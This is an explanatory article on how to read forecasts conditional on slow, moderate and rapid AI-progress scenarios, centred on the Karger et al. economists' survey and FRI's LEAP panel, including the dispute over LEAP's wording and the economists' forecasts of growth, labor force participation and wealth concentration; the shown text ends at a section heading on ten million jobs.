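# Forecasts conditional on scenarios of AI progress, and how to read them

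## What a conditional forecast says

A conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome that assumes a stated condition holds. An unconditional forecast weights every possible course of events by its probability. Researchers who study the effects of AI now often ask for both. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how fast the US economy would grow from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030. The median forecast was 2.5% a year unconditionally and 3.3% a year assuming rapid AI progress. The higher figure applies only if AI progress is rapid, so it is not a prediction of what growth will be. Nor is the gap between the two figures AI's contribution to growth, because the unconditional forecast already takes possible AI progress into account.

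The study comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs large forecasting surveys, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which each month asks computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers for forecasts about AI, and also surveys skilled forecasters and the public. Each round typically has a theme. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, which covered AI research and development, the building of very large data centers, and the valuations and hiring of technology companies.

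The skilled forecasters in both projects are "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptional accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those in the economists' study finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They earned these records on geopolitical questions, and it is an open question whether the skill carries over to the economics of AI in 2050.

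### What the two figures are

Each respondent gave a 50th-percentile forecast of growth, the value they thought growth was as likely to exceed as to fall short of, which is the median of their own probability distribution. For the unconditional case and for rapid progress, respondents also gave a 10th percentile (one chance in ten that growth is lower) and a 90th percentile (one chance in ten that it is higher). Karger and colleagues then weighted the sample of economists to match the experience and home continents of those they had invited, and took the median of the economists' answers.

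So 3.3% is the median of the economists' median forecasts. The medians of their 10th and 90th percentile forecasts under rapid progress are 1.2% and 5.5%. An economist who held all three views would not be surprised by growth of 2% or 5%, even if they knew that rapid progress was coming.

Nobody knows whether rapid AI progress is coming. The chance a forecaster gives to a scenario being the one that applies is its scenario probability, and the economists' average for rapid progress was 14%. The other 86% went to slower progress, where the 3.3% figure doesn't apply. Someone who says "if I miss the last train I'll be home at two" may be nearly certain of catching the train, so she isn't predicting that she will be home at two.

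The 2.5% figure is an unconditional forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary with the same title as the paper, respondents based it on their current beliefs about the rate of AI progress. It therefore already includes whatever growth economists expect from AI, with the possibility of rapid progress counted at its probability. Subtracting it from 3.3% compares one AI future with a blend of all of them, so the 0.8-point difference is not what rapid progress would add to an economy without AI.

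### How a person's forecasts fit together

The blend follows a rule, the law of total probability for expected values:

E[Y] = Σ P(s) × E[Y given s]

Here Y is the outcome, say annual growth, and s runs over the scenarios. P(s) is the probability of a scenario, and E[Y given s] is the expected value, or mean, of the outcome in that scenario. The rule multiplies each conditional expectation by the probability of its condition and adds up the products. An invented forecaster might hold these beliefs:

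| Scenario | Probability | Expected growth | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | 40% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Rapid | 10% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | | 2.4% |

Her unconditional expectation has to be 2.4%. She expects 4% growth if AI progress is rapid, twice what she expects if it is slow, but this raises her overall forecast only a little because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely. If she moved ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress, her forecast would rise to 2.6% without any change in her views about economics.

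The sum is valid only if the scenarios exclude one another and cover every case. Otherwise, a world that fits two scenarios is counted twice, and a world that fits none is left out. Suppose the forecaster's three scenarios omit a war that would halt AI development and leave average growth at zero. If she gives that war a 10% chance and scales her other probabilities down in proportion, her expected growth rate falls from 2.4% to about 2.2%.

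Written descriptions of the future seldom exclude one another neatly, since progress may be fast in software and slow in robots. Karger and colleagues therefore asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing which of the three scenarios best matches the world, and to give the probability that each would be the most common choice. Barring ties, exactly one scenario will be the most common choice, even if the world has features of several. The drawback is that "rapid" then means "closer to the rapid description than to the other two", which covers many different worlds.

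The law applies to means, but the survey collected medians. The two are equal when a distribution is symmetric but can differ when it has a long tail. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks that, given rapid progress, there is an 80% chance of 3% growth and a 20% chance of 8% growth. Her mean for that scenario is still 4%, but her median is 3%, and using medians in the formula gives 2.3% instead of 2.4%. Karger and colleagues applied the formula to medians to look for mistakes in individual answers, making what they call a "mild assumption" that the mean and median are equal. That assumption seems fair for growth over five years, but it is less reliable for outcomes where a small chance of something extreme accounts for much of the average.

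The law implies that a person's unconditional forecast, whether a median or a mean, must lie between her lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Somebody who expects 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three scenarios and 5% overall has contradicted herself, whatever probabilities she assigns to the scenarios. Karger and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters who had made this mistake to reconsider, and excluded their answers to that question if they still broke the rule. Forecasts that agree in this way are called coherent. A group's median forecasts may not be coherent even if each member's are, because the person with the median answer may differ from one question to the next.

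### Evidence and cause

A forecaster can be coherent and still give numbers that mislead anyone who wants to know how AI affects the economy, because learning that something is true is different from making it true.

A conditional forecast can be accurate without predicting what would happen if someone brought the condition about. If the lights in a neighbor's house are off at nine in the evening, the neighbor is probably out, but cutting the power to the house would turn off the lights without making the neighbor leave. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight extends the rule that correlation doesn't imply causation, writing that "conditional probabilities don't imply causation either." The post gives the example that people who read the blog may well be more charming than people who don't, but reading it will not make anyone charming.

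Texts on causation mark the difference with the word "do". E[Y given rapid] is the growth to expect on learning that progress is rapid. E[Y given do(rapid)] is the growth to expect if someone intervened to make progress rapid without changing its usual causes. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose growth depends only on whether there is an investment boom, and not on AI. A boom has a 20% chance, and the economy grows by 4% a year with one and 2% without. A boom also funds AI research, so rapid progress has a 40% chance in a boom and a 2.5% chance otherwise.

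The overall probability of rapid progress is then 10% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%), and four out of five rapid worlds are boom worlds. Expected growth is 3.6% given rapid progress (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2%) and about 2.3% given anything slower. A forecaster with these beliefs would be correct both to report a gap of 1.3 points between rapid and slower progress and to hold that speeding up AI by decree would add nothing to growth. Under do(rapid) she expects 2.4%, the same as her unconditional forecast. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an election with the same structure, in which the choice of president does not affect the risk of a nuclear attack, yet the risk is one in three given one winner and one in four given the other.

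Worlds with rapid AI progress would differ from worlds with slow progress in more than investment. Governments might have regulated less, or rivalry between states might have driven the spending. Some of these differences would raise growth and others, such as an arms race that disrupts trade, would lower it, so the gap in forecast growth between scenarios could overstate or understate the effect of AI.

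A conditional forecast can also differ from the causal effect of the condition when the condition does cause the outcome. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* gives the example of a law that would raise the chance of some outcome by either three or five percentage points, with even odds. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs the law only if the answer is five. If we learn that the law has passed, we should expect a five-point increase. But if the law were passed regardless of the study's result, we should expect four points, the average. Similarly, if governments and companies push AI ahead fastest in scenarios where they have found it economically beneficial, growth in scenarios of rapid AI progress will be higher than the growth we should expect from pushing AI ahead regardless.

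Philosophers encountered this problem in decision theory. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013), the online edition of a 1993 paper, credits Robert Stalnaker with proposing in 1972 that a person weighing an action should use the probability of a counterfactual ("if I were to do this, that would follow") instead of the ordinary conditional probability. A minister deciding whether to subsidize AI needs the counterfactual probability, but a pension fund that only wants to know what growth to expect once it sees AI advancing quickly can use the ordinary conditional probability, and the causes of that growth hardly matter to it.

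The economists' study supplies the ordinary sort. Its authors acknowledge in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from slow ones in ways that go beyond AI capabilities, so the gap between the scenarios is not "a cleanly identified causal effect of AI capabilities alone." Yet the abstract attributes around 10 million lost jobs to AI, a number that comes from subtracting the slow forecast from the rapid one. Much of the gap probably does reflect what economists think AI would do, since their written reasons focus on things like machines taking over jobs, but nobody can tell from the forecasts how much.

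### Why ask for them

Despite these difficulties, conditional forecasts are a useful addition to the unconditional forecast. The unconditional forecast concerns the world that will actually come about, but a single number doesn't show how the forecaster reached it. For example, two more invented forecasters might both expect growth of 2.8%. One shares the growth figures in the table above but gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress only 30%. The other shares the probabilities in the table but thinks that rapid progress would go with growth of 8%. Evidence that AI research is stalling would change the first forecaster's mind. The second is relying mainly on a view about how economies absorb technology, which new results from AI laboratories would do little to test. Asking for scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts separately reveals this difference, which is the main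 reason Karger and colleagues give for doing so.

Conditional forecasts also help when a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A published warning may lead people to prevent what it warns of, which makes the warning look mistaken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma and proposes conditional forecasts as a way out. Its example is climate projections, in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives future temperatures for each of several courses of air pollution. Such a set of forecasts can stay correct whichever course governments choose after reading it. However, only one course will happen, so the paper separates being right about the condition that can be observed from being right about the ones that cannot. If the panel of 2030 finds that AI progress was moderate,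 no growth statistic will ever show whether 3.3% was a good forecast.

The other use is preparation. A 14% chance of rapid progress is too high for a finance ministry to ignore, but it has little effect on an unconditional median. Karger and colleagues therefore asked respondents to forecast the effects of several policies both unconditionally and assuming rapid progress. The median economist thought that a program to retrain displaced workers would raise the share of adults working or looking for work in 2030 by half a percentage point unconditionally, and by a full point if AI progress is rapid. A government that had asked only for the unconditional forecast would have missed half of the program's possible benefit in the scenario where it would need the program most.

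## How the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were defined

FRI first used its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in the opening LEAP survey in June 2025. Karger and colleagues reused the same texts in the economists' study, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Each text describes in a few paragraphs what AI systems can do at the end of 2030. An economist who forecasts growth "assuming rapid progress" has to assume the capabilities described in the rapid scenario. The table summarizes the scenarios by domain.

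| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve things like solar cells, without revolutions | Automated researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months and find, say, tailored cancer cures |
| Software | About half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
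| Customer service | AI working alongside staff resolves most complaints | AI can replace nearly all staff if customers accept it | No human does better |
| Creative work | Decent short stories; novels need heavy rewriting; a 3-minute song on a par with a major label's | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing; songs as good as the labels' best | A prize-caliber novel and its film adaptation; an album of Grammy-winning caliber |
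| Assistance | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour; plans and books a family vacation | Rebooks the vacation when plans change; runs business projects that last several days | Negotiates book and film contracts; manages a publisher and a studio as well as very competent CEOs |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere that a person can | Robo-taxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can leave the road |
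| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people and without help | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing while doing the dishes |
| Factory robots | Repetitive precision work | Switch between tasks without much reprogramming | The full range of tasks, including the most dexterous |

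### What counts as achieved

An ability counts if some AI system has it, whether or not anyone uses it. Respondents read that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep AI out of work it could do. Most offices could therefore run much as they did in 2025 even under rapid progress, so an economist forecasting growth in that scenario has to judge for herself how quickly firms would adopt AI. The scenario descriptions don't always follow this rule. In the slow scenario, writers "enjoy a small productivity boost", which they could only get by using AI.

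The system's computing must also cost no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task." Presumably this means the time a person would need, but the wording is ambiguous. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to finish a job that would take a professional eight hours, and the professional earns $50 an hour. The limit on computing costs would be $400 if it were based on the professional's time, but about $8 if it were based on the system's. The rule counts only computing costs, so a household robot with a $200,000 body would meet it if its software were cheap to run.

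Finally, the system must be reliable, which typically means at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. This is much harder than giving an impressive demonstration. A robot that breaks a plate one in every ten times it loads the dishwasher wouldn't be reliable enough.

The scenarios refer to the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts stop at the beginning of that year. If the decisive advances came in the spring of 2030, a panel at the end of the year might well call progress rapid, but none of the resulting growth would fall within the forecast. A respondent's forecast for rapid progress therefore has to average over cases where the advances came early enough to affect growth before 2030 and cases where they didn't. For the questions about 2050, the scenarios stop twenty years early, so respondents have to imagine AI's progress over those years themselves.

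### Uneven progress

Karger and colleagues list five indicators behind the scenarios: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. If each could reach a slow, moderate or rapid level by 2030, there would be 243 combinations (3 to the power of 5). The scenario texts describe the three in which all five indicators reach the same level.

There is no strong reason to expect AI to progress equally fast in every domain. A system can be far better than people at writing software and hopeless at repairing a sink. Respondents read that progress might be uneven and that they should judge the scenarios "in sum", but the instructions didn't explain how to weight the domains. Suppose that in 2030 AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, but robots still can't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. One panelist might call this rapid progress because office work makes up so much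 of a rich economy. Another might average the domains and call it moderate. An economist forecasting employment "assuming moderate progress" doesn't know whether to include this case, and its effects on bookkeepers and plumbers would be very different from those of moderate progress in every domain.

Some questions in the economists' study help separate the kinds of progress that each scenario combines. Respondents divided 100 points among the five indicators according to their economic importance. They also gave the probability that by the end of 2030 a single commercial household robot could do at least four of five chores, such as laundry and basic cooking, as well as the median person and in more than 99% of attempts. But the forecasts of growth and employment are conditional on the whole scenario, so they don't show what an economist would expect if software advanced quickly and robots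 slowly.

Even if progress were perfectly even, three categories would be coarse. In the rapid scenario, research that once took years can take "days, weeks, or months". Cutting a three-year project to six months makes it six times faster, while cutting it to three days makes it 365 times faster. Both count as rapid, but they are unlikely to have the same effect on the economy. Two economists who give different growth forecasts for the rapid scenario may have different versions of it in mind, which makes it harder to measure what they disagree about.

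### The best match

Taken literally, the three scenario descriptions leave out most possible outcomes, such as AI stalling at its 2025 level or progressing far beyond the rapid scenario. They cover every outcome only because the panel picks the best match, so a complete stall counts as slow and superintelligence counts as rapid. The probability of the slow scenario therefore includes the chance that AI will be able to do much less than the slow description says.

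The best-match rule can also make a respondent's forecasts inconsistent with the formula from the previous section. The scenario probabilities are for which scenario the panel will choose, but the growth question asks for a forecast "assuming the rapid AI progress scenario", which a respondent could easily take to mean that every detail of the description comes true. Suppose she expects 4% growth in that case, but an average of only 3.4% across all the outcomes that a panel would call rapid, many of which fall short of the description. The formula requires the 3.4% figure, so if she answers 4%, her forecasts may not satisfy it even though she has made no mistake about AI or the economy.

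### The pull of a good story

In the rapid scenario, one AI agent writes a prize-caliber novel, turns it into a two-hour film, negotiates both contracts and launches the marketing, while other agents run the publishing company and the film studio. Details like these help readers picture an abstract level of capability, but they can also distort judgments of how likely it is.

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every world that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. People often judge the longer story more probable anyway, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement,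 and 85% chose the second. Professionals at a 1982 forecasting conference made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations and made it easier to imagine.

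The same thing could happen with the rapid scenario. The story about the novel, the film studio and the plumbing may feel more likely than the plainer claim that "AI surpasses people at most office work by 2030", but it can't be, because the plainer claim is true whenever the detailed story is. The best-match rule offers some protection, since a world can count as rapid without matching every detail. But under that rule, a respondent who treats the text as a checklist will give too low a probability. Ten independent details with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all coming true. The texts probably raise some people's estimates and lower others', and the answers don't show which effect is larger.

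### The dispute over LEAP's wording

FRI released its first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), on November 10, 2025. In it, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of slow progress. Within days, Bouchard (2025) criticized the report on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*.

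Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario is aggressive. She read it as describing "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do more or less whatever people can. A survey with this as its lowest option might lead respondents to treat large advances as the least they should expect. She pointed out that robots load dishwashers by the end of 2030 in the slow scenario, while forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform whose users she considers optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The scenario's robots work only in some homes and need occasional human help, which weakens the comparison. Bouchard put the chance of AI having the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

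One reader thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Connacher Murphy, the first-named author of the LEAP report, replied that some respondents had taken the opposite view and thought AI had already reached that scenario. The report describes it as one in which progress will "plateau at close-to-current levels". Murphy said that FRI had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but that every addition makes a survey longer and can lower the quality of the answers. He also argued that the best-match rule covers worlds where progress is slower than the slow scenario describes, and that FRI had not designed this question to capture extreme outcomes.

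Another commenter, Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, disagreed with Bouchard. He argued that if respondents had found the slow scenario very ambitious, they would have given it far more than 28%. Bouchard answered that a survey's results can't show that its wording was harmless, since people could also have taken a high figure for slow progress as evidence that respondents had seen through the framing. Only a comparison of two wordings could settle the question. She is right, and her examples show that wording can matter a great deal. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median date for AI to match people differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". In an FRI survey from the same year, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when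 they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. Murphy thought the extinction result reflected a special problem with very small probabilities, but he agreed that framing matters and said LEAP would include tests of it. None of this shows how much the wording of the slow scenario changed people's answers, or in which direction.

FRI's announcement of the results left out the words "best matching" and gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario, as if that were the probability of the novels and cancer cures it describes. Parts of the report left the words out too, and Murphy agreed to restore them. A more serious error remained. LEAP had asked respondents to forecast what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was.

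By early December FRI had changed the report to say that the average expert expects "23% of LEAP panelists" to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Some secondary accounts use the corrected wording, including one by the blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who gives both the 23% and the 28% as shares of panelists. Copies of the original report are still online, so readers may still come across "a 23% chance of rapid AI progress", where the 23% is a forecast of the share of panelists who will choose that scenario.

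### Vote shares and probabilities

A forecaster might be certain that 60% of the panel will choose moderate, 25% slow and 15% rapid. In the LEAP survey, she should answer 60% for moderate and 15% for rapid. In the economists' study, where respondents give the probability that a scenario will be the most common choice, she should answer 100% for moderate and 0% for rapid. If somebody reports her LEAP answers as probabilities, she will appear to give rapid a 15% chance of being the most common choice, even though she is certain it won't be.

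The two questions have the same answer only in special cases, for example if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous whatever happens. Otherwise her predicted vote share depends on both what she thinks will happen and how divided she expects the panel to be. The pseudonymous blogger titotal illustrates this with a panel of 57 in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 49 votes for it if it happens and 13 if it doesn't. On average, she expects about 21 votes, or 37% of the panel (titotal's rounding gives 20 votes). That is her best answer if FRI scores forecasts by their squared error, as titotal reports. If FRI used the absolute error, her best answer would be her median, 13 votes. Probably few respondents worked this out after reading three and a half pages of scenarios.

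At least one respondent misread the question: David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken the survey and worked for FRI, admitted this in the discussion. FRI had also described the question in several different ways, so titotal concluded that nobody can know which question the respondents thought they were answering. FRI corrected its description after people had already given their answers, so even the corrected sentence may be wrong about some respondents.

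FRI asked forecasters to predict a vote because experts in 2030 may well disagree about how fast AI has progressed. In that case no one could score a direct forecast of "rapid progress", but a vote would still have a definite result. FRI plans to poll the LEAP panel, or one with a similar mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, in December 2030. Ezra Karger, who worked on both projects, added that even a stubborn respondent who will call progress rapid no matter what happens can give an informative forecast of what his peers will say. But a prediction that half the panel will choose rapid is ambiguous. The forecaster might think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that everyone will recognize it, or that the panel will be evenly divided whatever happens. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability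 that each will be the most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would recognize rapid progress if it came.

Karger and colleagues used clearly better wording. They asked for real probabilities and told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. But the answers are still probabilities of how the experts will vote, rather than of the progress itself. In another of titotal's examples, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time if it happens, and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if progress is slower. She should therefore put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). How much this difference matters depends on whether one believes there is a fact about rapid progress independent of expert opinion. For a scenario made of novels, robots and cancer cures,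 there may be no better standard than the experts' verdict.

The economists' questionnaire kept some of the older wording, asking respondents to select the scenario that best represents their views, although their task was to give three probabilities. Right after the scenarios, it also shows LEAP's preliminary results, in which the average expert expected 29.8% of panelists to choose slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The questionnaire correctly labels these as shares of panelists, but they add up to 100% and look just like the probabilities respondents were asked to give. The economists' average probability for the moderate scenario was 47.4%. This may be a coincidence, and their figures for slow and rapid progress differ more from LEAP's, but leaving out the preliminary results would have been safer.

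The change in wording also makes it risky to compare the two surveys. One person could give both the economists' 14% for rapid progress and LEAP's 22.3%, so the lower figure doesn't show that the economists were more skeptical. If she thinks rapid progress has a 14% chance of winning the vote, and expects it to get 70% of the votes when it wins and about 14% when it loses, her expected vote share for it is about 22%.

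### The slow scenario in late 2026

In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. Because the scenario includes this figure, software is the easiest area in which to check the disagreement over whether it was ambitious or already out of date.

The closest measurement comes from METR, a research organization that estimates AI systems' "time horizons." A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's at 2 hours and 17 minutes, a figure Karger and colleagues used in a quiz for their respondents. The slow scenario's eight hours is three and a half times as long. If time horizons kept doubling about every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, they would reach eight hours in about thirteen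 months, while the slow scenario allowed more than five years.

In fact it took about six months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so AI passed the eight-hour mark on METR's tasks in February 2026, the month the economists' survey closed. Part of the increase comes from a new set of tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 itself to about three and a half hours, still below eight. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR also estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements beyond that point.

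METR's tasks, which cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, differ from freelance jobs, in which the client has often described the work badly and changes his mind halfway through. The slow scenario also requires human-level reliability and a limit on cost, and a 50% time horizon guarantees neither. Suppose one system always succeeds at half of the eight-hour jobs and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds at every job on half of its attempts. Both have a time horizon of eight hours, but only the first meets the slow scenario's description, because the second does no job as reliably as a professional. The best test would be a sample of paid jobs, with the clients deciding whether to accept the work. METR's results make it likely that AI already meets the software clause for well-specified jobs, but they don't show whether it does so for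 freelance work in general. They are even weaker evidence about the moderate scenario, which requires AI to do almost all jobs of up to five days.

Software is also only one part of the slow scenario, and a panel could still choose slow in 2030 if robots and research lag behind. But if one part of the scenario's text is out of date four years early, the forecasts that depend on it change their meaning. For example, a hypothetical forecaster in 2025 gives the slow scenario a 40% chance, made up of 30 points for a steady climb that reaches the slow text around 2030, with growth of 2.2% a year, and 10 points for an early stall, with growth of 1.8%. Her growth forecast for slow progress is the weighted average, 2.1%. By late 2026 she decides that AI has moved too fast for the steady climb, and she scales up her other probabilities in proportion. Slow progress now has a 14% chance, and her growth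 forecast for it is 1.8%. Her views on economics are the same, but her forecast has fallen because slow progress now includes only the early stall, which she thought was the less likely path when she answered the survey.

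## Economists' forecasts of growth and work under each scenario

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, and 147 (about 3%) finished it. Ninety of these were economists. The researchers later reduced the 90 to 69 by removing those who didn't meet their criteria, which included a PhD in economics or a related field and either a record of citations or a post at a top-100 institution.

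The survey took eight hours on average, so a low response was to be expected. It covered fifteen economic outcomes, most for both 2030 and 2050, and six policies. Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and ten could win $500 for the best written reasons.

The 69 economists who took part were less experienced than the group Karger and colleagues had invited (26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57%) and less likely to be in North America (35%, compared with 55%). The researchers had hoped for 50 "well-known" economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two took part. Of the rest, 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on the economics of AI.

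Karger and colleagues partly correct for this by weighting respondents to match the invited economists on experience and region. To find a weighted median, one sorts the answers from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until reaching half the total. The largest weight was 13 times the smallest. With these weights, the roughly 18 economists with long careers represent more than half of the profession, so a few of them can move a median a long way.

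The weighting had moderate to large effects on long-run forecasts of labor force participation, as Karger and colleagues say in one passage, though in another they write that it had "minimal effects". Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast of the participation rate in 2050 is 58% without weights and 55% with them. The weights also lower forecast growth under rapid progress, from 3.5% to 3.3% for 2030 and from 4.0% to 3.5% for 2050. Weighting is still the better choice, because senior North American economists are a large part of the group the survey was meant to represent. But it can't correct for differences that Karger and colleagues didn't measure, and the few people willing to spend a working day on these forecasts may think about AI differently from those who ignored the invitation.

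### The forecasts

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The median for rapid progress was lower, at 10%, because some economists gave it a much higher chance than the rest.

The table shows the economists' forecasts for the three main outcomes. Each figure is the weighted median of their median forecasts. Where the survey also asked for 10th and 90th percentiles, the medians of those are in parentheses.

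| Outcome | Latest figure | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.4% | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| Participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) |
| Participation, 2050 | 62.6% | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
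| Wealth share of top 10%, 2030 | 71.2% | 73.2% (69.0–78.0) | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% (69.8–80.4) |
| Wealth share of top 10%, 2050 | 71.2% | 75.0% (69.0–80.2) | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% (69.9–85.2) |

Economists forecast faster growth, lower labor force participation and more concentrated wealth in scenarios with faster AI progress. All the median forecasts have precedents. US growth averaged about 4.1% from 1951 to 1973, participation was below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid work, and Karger and colleagues note that the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939. But the forecast ranges are wide. The economists' median 10th-percentile forecast for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress is 1.0%, half their median forecast under slow progress.

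The economists expect rapid progress to add little unemployment. Their median forecast for the unemployment rate in 2050 is 6% under rapid progress and 5% under slow progress. The rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work or never started, and the economists' forecasts imply that there will be many of them. They still expect median household income in 2050, adjusted for inflation, to be higher under rapid progress, at $100,000 compared with about $92,000 under slow progress, even though they expect labor's share of national income to be lower, at 45% compared with 52%.

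The growth questions cover two five-year windows and leave out the fifteen years between them, including the 2030s, when the effects of rapid progress might be largest. Suppose that rapid progress in 2030 led to ten years of 8% growth, after which growth returned to 3.5%. The economy of 2050 would be about 50% larger than with steady 3.5% growth, but a forecaster who expected this boom would give the same two answers as one who expected no boom. Karger and colleagues estimate the size of the economy in 2050 by drawing a straight line between the two growth rates. On that assumption, real GDP would be $54.7 trillion under rapid progress, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion implied by the unconditional forecasts.

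The forecast for participation in 2030 under rapid progress is 59.3% in the text and 59.1% in the charts, probably because of a filtering rule. When an economist's answers for one year were inconsistent, Karger and colleagues dropped only that year's answers from the tables, but both years' answers from the line charts. The 2030 forecast therefore covers 63 economists in the table and 60 in the chart. For 2050, both cover 60 economists and give 55.0%.

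### Checking the answers

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each economist's 50th-percentile forecasts. Economists who failed a check received an email with the answers in question and could change or keep them. Those who spent a lot of time on this received another $50.

The first check uses the formula for combining scenarios to calculate an implied forecast, then compares it with the person's unconditional forecast. In the March 2026 paper, the check flags an answer only if the two differ by more than five times the unconditional forecast. For someone who forecast 2.5% growth, the implied figure would have to be above 15% or below −10%. For someone who forecast 61% participation, the gap would have to exceed 305 percentage points, which is impossible. As printed, the check could catch a gross typing error, such as 6% entered instead of 61%, but it would miss any ordinary inconsistency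 about participation or the wealth share. The intended threshold may have been 5%, which would flag a gap of more than an eighth of a point on a growth forecast of 2.5%. Readers can't tell from the paper how strict the check was.

The group's figures come close to satisfying the formula anyway. Weighting the medians in the table by the average scenario probabilities gives growth of 2.5% for 2030 and 2.6% for 2050, while the reported figure is 2.5% for both years. The largest gap is for participation in 2050, where the implied figure is 57.6% and the reported figure is 58.3%. The close fit is reassuring about the group, but individual economists could still have made errors that cancel out.

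Only the second check, that an unconditional forecast must lie within the range of the conditional ones, led to exclusions. If an economist broke this rule and didn't revise her answers, Karger and colleagues removed all her forecasts of that outcome for that year. This excluded between three and nine of the 69 economists, depending on the question.

The other checks looked for answers that were unusual but not necessarily mistaken. One flagged forecasts that didn't rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress, and another flagged anyone whose forecasts moved in the opposite direction from those of more than 85% of participants. An economist who forecast lower growth under rapid progress, believing it would probably end in disaster, could have received an email pointing this out. Karger and colleagues told people they didn't have to change answers that reflected their true beliefs, but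 an email from the organizers is still a nudge toward the majority. There was less pressure against forecasts simply for being high, since the limit for growth was 30% a year.

Revisions and exclusions together had small effects. Under rapid progress, the median growth forecast for 2030 fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the participation forecast for 2050 fell from 55.5% to 55.0%. The weighting changed the participation forecast six times as much.

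### Ten million jobs

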